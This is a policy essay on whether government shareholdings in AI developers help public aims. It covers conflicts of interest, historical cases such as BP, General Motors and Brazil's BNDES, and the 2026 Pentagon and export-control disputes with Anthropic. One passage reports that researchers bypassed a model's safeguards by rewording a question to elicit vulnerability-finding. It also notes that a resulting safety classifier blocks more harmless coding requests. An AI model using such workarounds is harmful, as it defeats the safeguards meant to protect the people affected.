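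The expectation of a government rescue could matter a great deal in AI, because developers have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. If lenders believed that the federal government would not let OpenAI fail, they would lend to it at lower interest rates, and it could sign even larger contracts. The government could create that belief without owning shares. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a federal guarantee could help pay for chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

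A stake would make such a refusal harder to believe. Strada argues that politicians might rescue a company to avoid the embarrassment of a failed investment. They have reason to fear that embarrassment. CSIS notes that Republicans used the collapse of Solyndra, a solar company with a federal loan guarantee, to attack the Obama administration, while ignoring the success of Tesla's loan under the same programme.

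### The stakes taken since 2025

Nobody has yet documented a case of a US agency dropping a rule or an investigation to protect one of the new stakes. That is weak reassurance, because most of the stakes are recent and it is hard to detect when an agency never opens an investigation.

The sums at stake are now large enough to notice. At Intel's late October share price, a decision that lowered the price by a tenth would cost the government $4.1 billion on paper, nearly half of what it paid for its stake.

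The clearest case of a government trading a security rule for money did not involve shares. The US government lets Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China and takes part of the revenue. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that Washington demanded this money in return for lifting export controls that it had justified on security grounds. Under the terms Trump announced in December 2025 for Nvidia's H200 chip, the government takes 25%, or $250 million on $1 billion of sales. Even if the chips cost nothing to make, a 5% shareholder could claim at most $39.5 million from the same sales after tax. A payment tied to the sales that a rule restricts therefore gives a government a much stronger reason to relax the rule than a small shareholding does.

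Even here, money may not have been why the government allowed the sales. Nvidia said in July 2025 that the government had assured it of licences for an earlier chip, the H20, and news of the revenue payments came only in August. Officials may have decided to allow the sales for other reasons and then asked for a share of the revenue.

### Favouring one company over its rivals

Corporate tax gives a government roughly the same interest in every company. If a decision moves $1 billion of profit from OpenAI to Anthropic, the Treasury collects 21% either way, assuming both pay tax. If the government also owns 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, the same decision costs it $39.5 million, which is 5% of the after-tax profit. That is a trivial sum for a government, but it gives the government a financial reason to favor OpenAI.

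A government can favour one developer without bending a safety rule, by giving it a faster permit, an earlier look at a planned regulation or a large contract. The Cato Institute complains in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that after the government agreed to invest in a rocket motor business owned by L3Harris, the company won two very large orders for missile engines from the administration and the arms maker Lockheed Martin. But the Pentagon badly wanted more missiles, which would explain both the investment and the orders. To show favouritism, a critic would need to identify a competitor that offered an equally good product on similar terms and lost.

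Investors seem to expect some benefit from having the government as a shareholder. Fortune (2026) reported in August that traders had made a lot of money by following the government's purchases, and that market strategists thought scrutiny from Congress and the courts could undo many of the gains. The expectation of a benefit can hurt competitors before any official acts, because it helps the favoured company raise money and hire staff.

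### Pressure on what a model may say

Chatbots answer political questions for millions of people, so a government that owned part of a chatbot's developer might want to influence the answers. In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government's power over speech but leaves private companies largely free to decide what they publish. Whether it would restrict a part-owned developer therefore depends on whether the developer counts as part of the government.

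The main test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michael A. Lebron, Petitioner v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Amtrak, the national passenger railway, had refused a billboard display by Lebron because it was political. Amtrak's founding law said it was not a government agency, but the court held that it was part of the government for First Amendment purposes because the government had created it by special law to pursue government objectives and kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. *Dep't of Transp. v. Ass'n of Am. Railroads* (2015), a later Supreme Court case about Amtrak, confirmed that actual federal control matters more than what Congress calls a company.

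If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, the company would clearly fail this test, since the government did not create it and could not appoint its board. Even a company half owned by the government might fail. The government took over the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008, but a federal appeals court held in 2017 that the company had not become part of the government, because the takeover was not permanent.

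A part-owned developer could therefore keep setting its own rules for what its model says. But users could not sue it for political bias as they could sue a government body. If the developer changed its model's answers to please the government, users would have to show that officials had forced it to. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views on the government's behalf. Officials may still use persuasion, and owning shares gives them many opportunities to do so.

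Officials can also apply pressure without owning anything. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The following February, the government threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it agreed by a deadline to let the government use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Anthropic said it had accepted most of the demands and was holding out for two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. A shareholding would have added little to those threats, though a company partly owned by the government might have given way earlier and in private.

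### Non-voting shares and equal stakes

Jim Millstein, who managed the Treasury's stake in the insurer AIG after the financial crisis, expects future administrations to keep buying shares. He says in Columbia Law School's *Uncle Sam, Shareholder* (2026) that guardrails will be important.

Non-voting shares are the simplest safeguard. They stop officials from using votes to make a company serve a political purpose, but they don't reduce the financial conflict of interest, because they lose as much value as ordinary shares when a rule hurts the company. A golden share like the one in US Steel has the opposite effect, since it gives the government power over the company but no claim on the profits that a rule might reduce.

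A government that gives up its votes may still influence the company's decisions. Although the US government promised to vote with Intel's board, the Council on Foreign Relations describes it as behaving like an activist investor, with small holdings but significant leverage over companies' decisions. That leverage comes from tariffs, licences and contracts, which the government controls regardless of its voting rights.

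Equal percentage stakes in all the leading developers would reduce the risk that the government favours one of them and slightly increase the risk that it protects all the established companies together. If the government owned 5% of both OpenAI and Anthropic, it would neither gain nor lose when profit moved from one to the other. But it would lose money whenever a newcomer in which it held no shares took customers from either. It would also gain more when profits rose across the industry. If a merger let developers charge their customers $10 billion more, the government's claim on the extra profit would be $2.5 billion, compared with $2.1 billion if it owned no shares.

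### An independent fund

Norway's sovereign wealth fund is the usual model for keeping political influence out of public shareholdings. The central bank manages it under rules set by the finance ministry and parliament. The fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any one company, and publishes its investments and how it votes.

The Norwegian fund's most useful protection is that it invests only outside Norway. The Norwegian government seldom regulates the companies the fund invests in, so it has little opportunity to go easy on them. An American fund holding shares in OpenAI and Anthropic would lack that protection. It could copy the Norwegian approach only by swapping its AI shares for a broad portfolio of foreign ones, and then the public would no longer share directly in the gains from AI.

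Norway has also had trouble keeping its financial interests separate from its principles. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the system for excluding companies from its sovereign wealth fund on ethical grounds while the rules were reviewed. The government had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies. The case shows elected politicians relaxing a standard partly because applying it could be expensive for the state, although the standard governed what the fund could own rather than how companies must behave.

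In the United States, the 2026 Supreme Court ruling makes an independent board harder to design. If Congress created a fund and protected its directors from dismissal, the president could argue that the protection was unconstitutional. The court upheld the Federal Reserve's independence, but it is unclear whether it would treat a new investment fund the same way. Congress could instead give the shares to a private trust whose trustees the president does not appoint, but it would then have less control over how the trust used public wealth.

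The retirement fund for federal employees is a more modest precedent. It holds roughly $1 trillion, much of it in funds that track whole stock markets. The law forbids its board and other government agencies from voting the shares, so private managers vote them. A public AI fund could work the same way. That would keep a president from using the votes, but he would still know that the fund's value depended on how his regulators treated AI companies.

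### What General Motors showed

After General Motors' bankruptcy in 2009, the US government owned about 61% of the company. The Obama administration decided it would vote only on important matters such as the choice of directors and major transactions, stay out of daily management, and sell its shares as soon as practicable. The government sold the last of them in December 2013 and lost more than $10 billion on the investment overall.

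The limits held fairly well inside the administration, but they did not bind Congress. In June 2009 Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee overseeing the rescue, persuaded the company to keep open a parts depot in his Massachusetts district. Later that year Congress gave dealers the right to go to arbitration to challenge a carmaker's decision to drop them.

General Motors is also a rare test of whether ownership weakened safety enforcement. The federal road safety agency considered investigating airbag failures in the company's small cars in 2007 and again in 2010, and declined both times. The cause turned out to be a faulty ignition switch, to which the company's compensation fund later attributed 124 deaths. The government was the main shareholder at the time of the second decision, but it is hard to blame the shareholding because the agency had made the same decision when the government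 owned no shares. The Transportation Department's inspector general blamed poor data and analysis.

### Fixed dates for sale

A government's promise to sell its shares eventually may do little to limit how long it holds them. The 2008 rescue also gave the US government rights to 79.9% of Fannie Mae and its sister company Freddie Mac, and it still held those rights in late 2025. A sale date written into law would be firmer and would limit how long the conflict between owning and regulating could last.

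However, a single sale date gives officials a new reason to hold back bad news until after the sale. Suppose the government has to sell its 5% of OpenAI in June, and in April a regulator finds a fault that would lower the share price by a tenth. If officials keep the finding secret until July, the government saves about $4.3 billion at the expense of whoever buys the shares. If the law instead required it to sell a twentieth of the stake every three months, the same delay would save only about $213 million.

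Scheduled sales would suit a government that wanted shares only as payment for its help, but not one that wanted to hold AI shares for decades and pay dividends to citizens, unless it reinvested the proceeds elsewhere. Buyers would also need protection, such as a rule that the government cannot sell its shares in a company until an agency has published any serious findings about that company.

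## When do shares achieve what contracts, regulation and vetoes cannot?

Shares help most when they carry the right to decide questions that no contract or law has settled, and a small stake seldom carries that right. Even a large stake can fail to give a government influence, as when BP refused to favour Britain in the 1973 oil shortage although the British government owned nearly half of the company. In June 2026 the US government used export law to get Anthropic to change its safeguards within three weeks, without owning any of the company. Of the six public needs, a stake is well suited to giving the public a share of the gains. It can also help a government bargain for testing rights and early information where no law provides them.

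### What contracts leave open

Suppose Larkspur, the invented company from earlier sections, sells its offline translation software to an agency. The contract lists the languages, the speed and the price. A year later, researchers discover that a certain phrase in a document makes the software skip whole paragraphs. Nobody foresaw this, so the contract does not oblige Larkspur to fix it. Larkspur's owners decide whether its engineers spend the next month on the repair or on something more profitable.

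Economists call such a contract incomplete. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1990, that ownership matters because contracts are incomplete. If a contract could cover every event, it would make little difference who owned Larkspur, since the owner would only be carrying out the contract. In practice, contracts leave some decisions open, and the owner has the right to make them, which economists call residual control.

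The agency can still offer to pay for the repair. If the repair costs Larkspur $100,000 and the fault costs the agency $1 million, both gain from any price in between. But the agency then has to pay for a repair it could have ordered if it had owned Larkspur, and the more it has built its work around the software, the more Larkspur can charge. An agency that expects this will rely on the software less from the start. In the theory, the main harm from leaving decisions with the wrong owner is that people don't make useful investments because they fear a bad bargain later.

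Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied the idea to governments in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997). They asked when a state should run a service itself rather than hire a private company. Their main example was prisons, where a contractor can save money in ways that no contract fully describes, such as hiring less experienced guards.

The same problem could arise at an AI developer. Suppose Larkspur now trains its own models, and its government contract does not mention a month-long safety check that the company has always done. Dropping the check would save Larkspur $10 million and add $30 million to the expected harm to the public. A private owner that looks only at its own profit would drop the check, but a government that owned the whole company and cared about the public would keep it.

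Private ownership also has an advantage in the theory, because it can give managers a stronger incentive to innovate. Suppose Larkspur's managers could invent a better check, worth $40 million to the public, with extra effort that costs them $15 million. Nobody can order them to invent it, but if they own the company, they can charge the government for it. If the two sides split its value equally, the managers get $20 million, so they go ahead. Managers of a state laboratory who expected a reward of only $4 million would not make the effort.

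In the 1997 model, effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but damages quality by *b*(*e*). A private owner keeps cutting until one more unit of effort saves only what the effort costs, or *c*′(*e*) = 1. The level of effort that is best for everyone is lower because the damage also matters, and it satisfies *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1. State managers cut less than private owners, but they also innovate less.

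The case for public ownership is therefore strongest where cost-cutting could badly damage something a contract can't specify and where new ideas matter little. Hart and his colleagues thought the case was very strong for the police and the armed forces and reasonable for prisons, but they favoured private companies for rubbish collection and for making weapons. Frontier AI is hard to place because a developer could do great harm by skipping a check, but the public also depends heavily on its new ideas.

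### What a part-owner lacks

A government that owns 5% of Larkspur gets very little of this right to decide, because it cannot outvote the founders. If they drop the safety check, the government's shares gain about $500,000 from the extra profit, but the public bears $30 million of expected harm. If the shares carry no votes, the government's only say comes from any side agreement. Microsoft's contract rights at OpenAI were valuable because they settled matters that its shares did not.

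A golden share gives the government a small part of an owner's right to decide, as the veto over US Steel's plant closures showed. But a veto covers only the decisions its drafters thought to list. The company could, for example, keep a plant covered by the veto open but run it badly.

The theory also understates a government's power, because it mostly describes two parties who can bargain but can't change the law. A legislature can pass a new rule after a problem appears, and the rule binds companies even if the state owns no shares in them. A government therefore already has a kind of reserve power over every company in its territory. Shares are useful only if they add something to that power, or work where using it is slow or disputed.

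### Britain and BP

In 1914 the Royal Navy was switching from coal to oil, and Britain produced almost no oil. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, persuaded Parliament to invest £2.2 million in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, later renamed BP, in return for a majority of the shares. The government could also appoint two directors with a veto over the board's decisions. Formally, the government had the owner's right to decide everything the company's contracts left open.

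The British government gave up most of its veto right at once. In a letter sent with the agreement, the Treasury promised to interfere as little as possible in ordinary business and to use the veto only on matters such as foreign and military policy, the company's supplies to the navy, or a sale of the company. The two directors apparently never used it. Private shareholders and foreign governments would have been wary of an oil company that took daily orders from London.

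The British navy got its oil from the Anglo-Persian Oil Company through a separate long-term supply contract. The government could have signed such a contract without buying shares, though the company badly needed the capital and might not have been able to supply the oil without it. The shares mattered more for who would own the company. Churchill feared that Royal Dutch Shell would buy it, and a supply contract could not have prevented that. Because the government held a majority of the shares, nobody could take over the company without the government's consent.

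In October 1973 Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling to certain countries. Britain's prime minister, Edward Heath, asked the heads of BP and Shell to keep Britain fully supplied. By then the government owned just under half of BP, but it was by far the largest shareholder and still appointed two directors. BP's chairman, Eric Drake, refused to favour Britain. BP had customers under contract in other countries, and their governments could have retaliated against the company. Drake told Heath he would need a written instruction, which might have given BP a legal excuse for breaking those contracts. Heath had taken Britain into the European Community that January, and he did not give a written order to cut off the other members.

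Shell, in which the British government owned no shares, also refused, so owning nearly half of BP did not get Britain better treatment in the shortage. The companies spread the shortfall across their customers instead. In December, Parliament gave ministers powers to control the supply and use of fuel within Britain.

The government could probably have forced BP to comply if it had been willing to accept the consequences. A state that owned half of OpenAI could face a similar choice. If computing power ran short and ministers wanted the company to serve domestic hospitals before foreign customers, their votes might let them require it, but foreign governments would know the ministers were responsible.

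### Brazil's minority holdings

Brazil offers better statistical evidence on small stakes. Its state development bank, BNDES, bought minority stakes in many listed companies, usually leaving private owners in charge. In *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder* (2013), Carlos Inoue, Sergio Lazzarini and Aldo Musacchio used data on 367 Brazilian companies from 1995 to 2009 to compare how companies performed with and without the bank as a shareholder.

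The bank's stakes were associated with higher profits relative to assets, and with more investment at companies that had good opportunities but were short of money. The most natural explanation is that long-term capital was scarce in Brazil and the bank supplied it. The benefits shrank as the country's financial markets developed. They were also much smaller at companies in larger business groups, which already had other sources of money and whose controlling families could move the bank's money to other parts of the group.

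The study measures profit and investment, so it cannot show whether the bank persuaded any company to do something of public value that shareholders disliked. The bank may also have picked companies that were about to improve. If scarce capital explains the results, there is little reason to expect much from a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, which have plenty of private investors. The Brazilian results would be far more relevant to a young developer in a country with few venture funds.

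Small state holdings in Brazil became powerful when several of them acted together. The government was unhappy that the mining company Vale had laid off workers in 2008 and was slow to invest in Brazilian steel mills. In 2011, after pressure from the government, Vale's controlling shareholders replaced its chief executive, Roger Agnelli. The state development bank, BNDES, and the pension funds of state-owned companies together owned most of the holding company that controlled Vale. This gave the government something close to ordinary control, although it also needed support from a private bank, Bradesco. A government that owned 5% of an AI company without such allies could not do the same.

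### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government twice tried tools other than shareholdings on Anthropic in 2026. The first dispute began because one side no longer liked the terms of a contract. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the military used Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

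In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new military platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". This clause would have moved much of the right to decide from the seller to the buyer, since the military could have used Claude for any legal purpose, including those nobody had yet thought of. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

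On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. His two threats seemed inconsistent, because labelling the company a supply-chain risk would treat Claude as a danger to national security, while using the Defense Production Act to compel its supply would treat it as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

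The Pentagon could simply have ended its contract with Anthropic. Instead of going through ordinary procurement channels, it invoked a rarely used supply-chain law, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The department actually based its supply-chain designations on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had not first given the company a proper chance to respond. The government had justified its actions in a four-page document and had since abandoned its main argument, that Anthropic might have secret access to models already installed on military networks. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she struck down one of the two designations and blocked the government-wide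 ban and the order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

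Anthropic made its concessions during the negotiations, when the Pentagon was an unhappy customer. After the ultimatum, it kept its last two restrictions despite losing business. The Pentagon changed suppliers instead, and by mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). A buyer with several good suppliers can get the terms it wants from one of them without persuading all of them.

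A 5% stake would not have let the Pentagon insist on its clause, but it might have made the government more cautious about a ban. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation, 5% was worth $19 billion. If a ban had lowered the company's value by a tenth, the government would have lost $1.9 billion on paper. A financial stake in a company it regulates can discourage a government from abusing its power as well as from imposing justified rules.

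Whether the Pentagon was trying to steer Anthropic is also debatable, because steering, as the term is used here, must create public value. Officials thought a contractor was trying to overrule elected leaders on how to defend the country, while Anthropic thought a customer was demanding uses that its product could not safely handle. A tool that forced the company to give way would have served the public only if the officials were right.

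### The export control of June 2026

The second dispute produced quicker results. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

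In 1973 Heath declined to put such an instruction in writing, but the US Commerce Department issued one in writing under export law, and a company worth nearly a trillion dollars obeyed the same day.

Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, reportedly set this in motion. Its researchers found that they could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities by rewording a question, and Amazon took the finding to the White House. Some reports say it told Anthropic first. Roytburg notes that Amazon's interests were mixed, because it also sells models that compete with Anthropic's. Its shares probably had little to do with its influence here, since its researchers reportedly tested the model after the public release.

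Anthropic disputed the danger. In its tests, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and one of those models was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the US government could not switch off. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability to find vulnerabilities a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. One signatory, Chris Wysopal, pointed out that companies use such models to find flaws in their own software, so taking the models offline hurt defenders too.

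Anthropic nevertheless changed its product, working with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to customers the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the public had been without it for 18 days.

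Anthropic also committed to giving the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a wide release. It promised to tell officials quickly about serious ways around the safeguards, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work with its competitors on a voluntary industry standard.

Some of this would have happened anyway. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it describes the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It also had its own reasons to fix a known weakness. The order probably led Anthropic to introduce the new classifier sooner, make it stricter and offer more to the government's testers. These changes count as steering if they made the public safer. That is plausible for the testing but less clear for the classifier, which mainly blocked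 something weaker models could already do.

The Commerce Department imposed the 18-day pause with a letter. If a new model adds a tenth to Anthropic's sales, as an earlier section assumed, 18 days without it would cost the company about $230 million. The government would have had to offer roughly that much to get the same pause by contract.

The order had large disadvantages as a way to govern AI. Officials gave the company no detailed reasons and used an export law to deal with a problem that also existed at home. The order affected American users only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. If developers learn to verify nationality, the next order might leave a dangerous model available to everyone in the United States. The four commitments, as announced, are also public promises that the government could not enforce in court.

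Foreign shareholdings did not protect access either. State funds from Singapore and Qatar had invested in Anthropic, but Singaporeans and Qataris lost access along with everyone else. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Matching tools to the six needs

The best tool for each public need depends mainly on whether the government can describe in advance what it wants, and whether complying would put a company at a disadvantage to its rivals.

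| Public need | Best tool | What a stake could add |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions suited to government work | Purchase contract, with more than one supplier | Very little |
| Protection of model weights from theft | Regulation, backed by conditions on energy or land | Earlier warning of security problems |
| Access for outside testers before release | Regulation; until then, a signed agreement | A reason for the company to sign |
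| Safety measures that cost the company money or time | Regulation of all leading developers | Little, unless it comes with a veto |
| Products for needs with little profit in them | Purchase guarantee or a grant of computing power | Very little |
| A public share of the gains | Non-voting stake or tax | The gains themselves |

A contract can cover most of what an agency needs from a **government version of a model**, including which languages the model must handle, how soon the agency gets each update, and how long the developer must support an old version. The Anthropic dispute suggests adding terms on how the parties will settle a disagreement over a new use and how the agency can keep working while it moves to another supplier. Owning shares would not make either term easier to write.

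**Protecting model weights** is harder to buy through a contract, because the agency would have to specify defences against attacks that nobody has seen yet. A regulator with technical staff can raise the standard as attackers improve. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyberattacks, whoever owns the company. A government can reinforce such a rule by attaching security conditions to something developers want, such as land. In July 2025 the US Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres. If it leases land there instead of selling it, it can require an annual security inspection and refuse to renew the lease after a bad one.

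A golden share would protect a company's model weights only in unusual cases, such as a plan to sell the company or move its training abroad. Even in those cases, it would mostly cover what existing powers do not, because the US and UK governments can already review many foreign takeovers on security grounds.

For **outside testers**, a law would be the most reliable tool, because the company could not cancel it when a test went badly. The federal government has so far kept testing voluntary. According to The Cairo Review, an executive order of 2 June 2026 rejects licensing for frontier models and sets up a 30-day process in which developers can let officials test a model before release. Some AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects them to take part. Declining would be risky for a developer after what happened to Fable 5, but an expectation is a weak basis for testing,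 because a later administration may not share it.

**Costly safety measures** need a rule that covers every leading developer. Suppose a month's delay costs a company $100 million in sales, and another $300 million if customers leave for rivals that didn't wait. If a government uses ordinary shares or a golden share to stop only one company, that company loses $400 million. A rule that makes every developer wait costs each $100 million, so they have less reason to fight it. The rule still has to deal with foreign developers, whose customers may not care how long the models were tested.

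A government can get **products that would otherwise earn little profit** by promising to buy them. If it guaranteed $20,000 per utility for software to protect 1,000 small water utilities, the resulting $20 million market would interest many start-ups. If nobody knows yet what a useful product would look like, as with a treatment for a rare disease, free computing power may work better, especially if the government provides it in stages, as South Korea does. A frontier developer could join such a programme, but smaller companies would be more likely to change their plans for it.

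The government would most need a stake to give the public a share of the gains, mainly while developers are making losses and owe little tax. Once developers make large, steady profits, a tax would reach all of them, not only those that handed over shares.

### The terms a stake would need

A stake could therefore help give the public a share of the gains, get testers access and, to a lesser extent, protect model weights. Each of these would require a different side agreement.

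A stake meant to share the gains has to keep its value when the company issues shares, is sold or reorganises. If a government owns 50 of Larkspur's 1,000 shares and Larkspur sells 250 new ones, its holding falls from 5% to 4%. The government loses nothing if the new shares sell at a fair price, because 4% of the richer company is worth as much as 5% was before. But it would lose money if Larkspur issued them cheaply to its founders. The government therefore needs the right to buy its portion of any new shares at the price others pay, and to receive the same price per share as the founders if someone buys the company. Its claim also has to carry over to any new company that takes on the business, since companies such as OpenAI have reorganised more than once.

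An agreement on testing has to be specific. Larkspur might promise to give government-chosen testers each major new model at least 30 days before release, with its planned safeguards and enough computing power to run the tests. Testers also need a version without the safeguards, to find out what the model could do if someone got around them. If they find a serious fault, Larkspur's board should have to reply in writing before the release. These duties should continue after the government sells its shares.

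To protect the weights, the agreement could require an annual independent security audit, notice of any serious breach within a day or two, and a few staff with security clearance who can receive secret warnings. The government should also promise not to pass on what it learns. Otherwise the company would have good reason to tell it as little as possible.

Delaware law makes it somewhat easier for a company to promise a shareholder that it will not take certain actions without the shareholder's consent. Since 2024 it has expressly allowed such agreements with current or prospective shareholders. The law sets no minimum holding, so one share could be enough. Lenders and large customers also negotiate restrictions on what a company may do, but a government that wanted a say in the release of new models might have a slightly stronger position in court as a shareholder.

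The promises also need a penalty large enough to deter developers from breaking them. A $5 million fine would not stop a developer that could earn $380 million by releasing a model a month early. But American courts may refuse to enforce a contractual fine far larger than the other party's likely loss, and the loss from one missed safety test is almost impossible to calculate.

A conditional warrant, like the one in the Intel deal, could deter a developer from releasing a model without the promised tests. Suppose Larkspur's 1,000 shares are worth $50 million in total, and the warrant would let the government buy 100 new shares for almost nothing after such a release. The government would then own 100 of 1,100 shares, worth about $4.5 million, at the other shareholders' expense. If an early release would earn Larkspur $3 million, its owners would do better to wait. A court might still treat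 the warrant as a disguised fine, but Larkspur would not need cash to pay it, and the penalty would grow with the company's value.

### The case for a stake as a complement

Supporters can argue that a government stake fills gaps left by regulation and contracts, even if it isn't better than either. New rules take years to write, and officials who know little about a technology tend to write bad ones. A government observer on an AI developer's board might hear about a dangerous new capability months before the company announced it. The government could then prepare the right tests, warn power grid operators or draft a rule in time.

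This access to information is a real advantage, but shares are not the only way to get it. A law can require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic committed in June to provide much of the same information without a shareholding. An observer would also learn something about why the company made its choices, which formal reports usually leave out. But managers might speak less freely with an official in the room and hold the most sensitive discussions elsewhere.

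A stronger argument for shares is that they create a lasting relationship. The Pentagon and Anthropic went from signing a contract to a lawsuit in less than eight months. After a dispute, a customer can leave and its officials may stop talking to the supplier, but a shareholder still owns its shares and has a reason to want the company to do well. If officials and Anthropic's managers had met every month for years, they might have settled the two disputed restrictions quietly. But the two sides did discuss them by email for three months, and their disagreement was about principle. The government was also still discussing sensitive work with Mythos while it defended the ban in court. The relationship survived without a shareholding because each side wanted something from the other.

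A stake could have the most influence where no law exists yet. In June 2026, nobody had settled who decides whether a finished model is safe to release. The Cairo Review describes cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House as improvising the decision among themselves. A side agreement signed beforehand could have set out who would examine the flaw, how quickly, and what Anthropic had to do in the meantime. That would have been better for both sides than an order issued on a Friday evening without detailed reasons.

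Such an agreement would matter most to governments with few powers over the developer. The United States can restrict an American company's exports, and the European Union can deny it a large market. A smaller country that depends on a foreign developer can do neither very effectively. By investing when the developer needs capital, it might get a promise of continued access or of early warning about dangerous models. But the promise would be of little use if the developer's home government forbade the company to keep it.

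### Soft nationalisation

Some analysts expect governments to gain power over AI developers by combining many partial controls without taking the companies over, which they call soft nationalisation. The Cairo Review describes it as a process that happens in stages in the United States. First, the government learns what developers are doing through testing and reporting. Then it sets conditions on who may use the most capable models and when developers may release them. Later, developers and the state come to depend on each other through classified projects, military purchasing and priority access to chips and power. A full takeover would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred.

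The argument rests partly on the difficulty of a takeover. The government would have to compensate owners of companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, defend the seizure in court, and separate the developers from the cloud companies and customers they work with. Officials have little reason to do this if they can get the access and restrictions they want in other ways. According to the essay, the result would probably resemble the arms industry, where companies remain private but depend on the state and work under its security rules.

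The events of 2026 fit this description fairly well. Within about four months, the US government used purchasing terms, supply-chain law, export controls and a voluntary testing scheme on one company, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act. None of these required it to own shares. Judging by those months, the essay seems right to conclude that the contest is now over authority rather than ownership.

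But a government with many controls may not have a coherent policy. The Defense Department was trying to drive Anthropic out of military work while other agencies were discussing how to use its newest model. Judges have blocked some of the measures and upheld others. The cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that Anthropic and the administration would soon make up, "and then in six weeks it'll happen again". A developer that cannot tell what the government will demand next may become cautious about releasing useful models, or focus on pleasing officials instead of making its models safer.

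A small stake would be another partial control in this system, and one of the weaker ones for changing a developer's conduct. It could also encourage customers abroad to switch to openly available models. The Cairo Review warns that each sudden intervention from Washington makes these models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to them. A hospital in Brazil that lost Fable 5 for 18 days might reasonably prefer a model it can keep on its own computers. If the US government also owned part of the developer, the hospital would have another reason to doubt that the company could refuse the next order.
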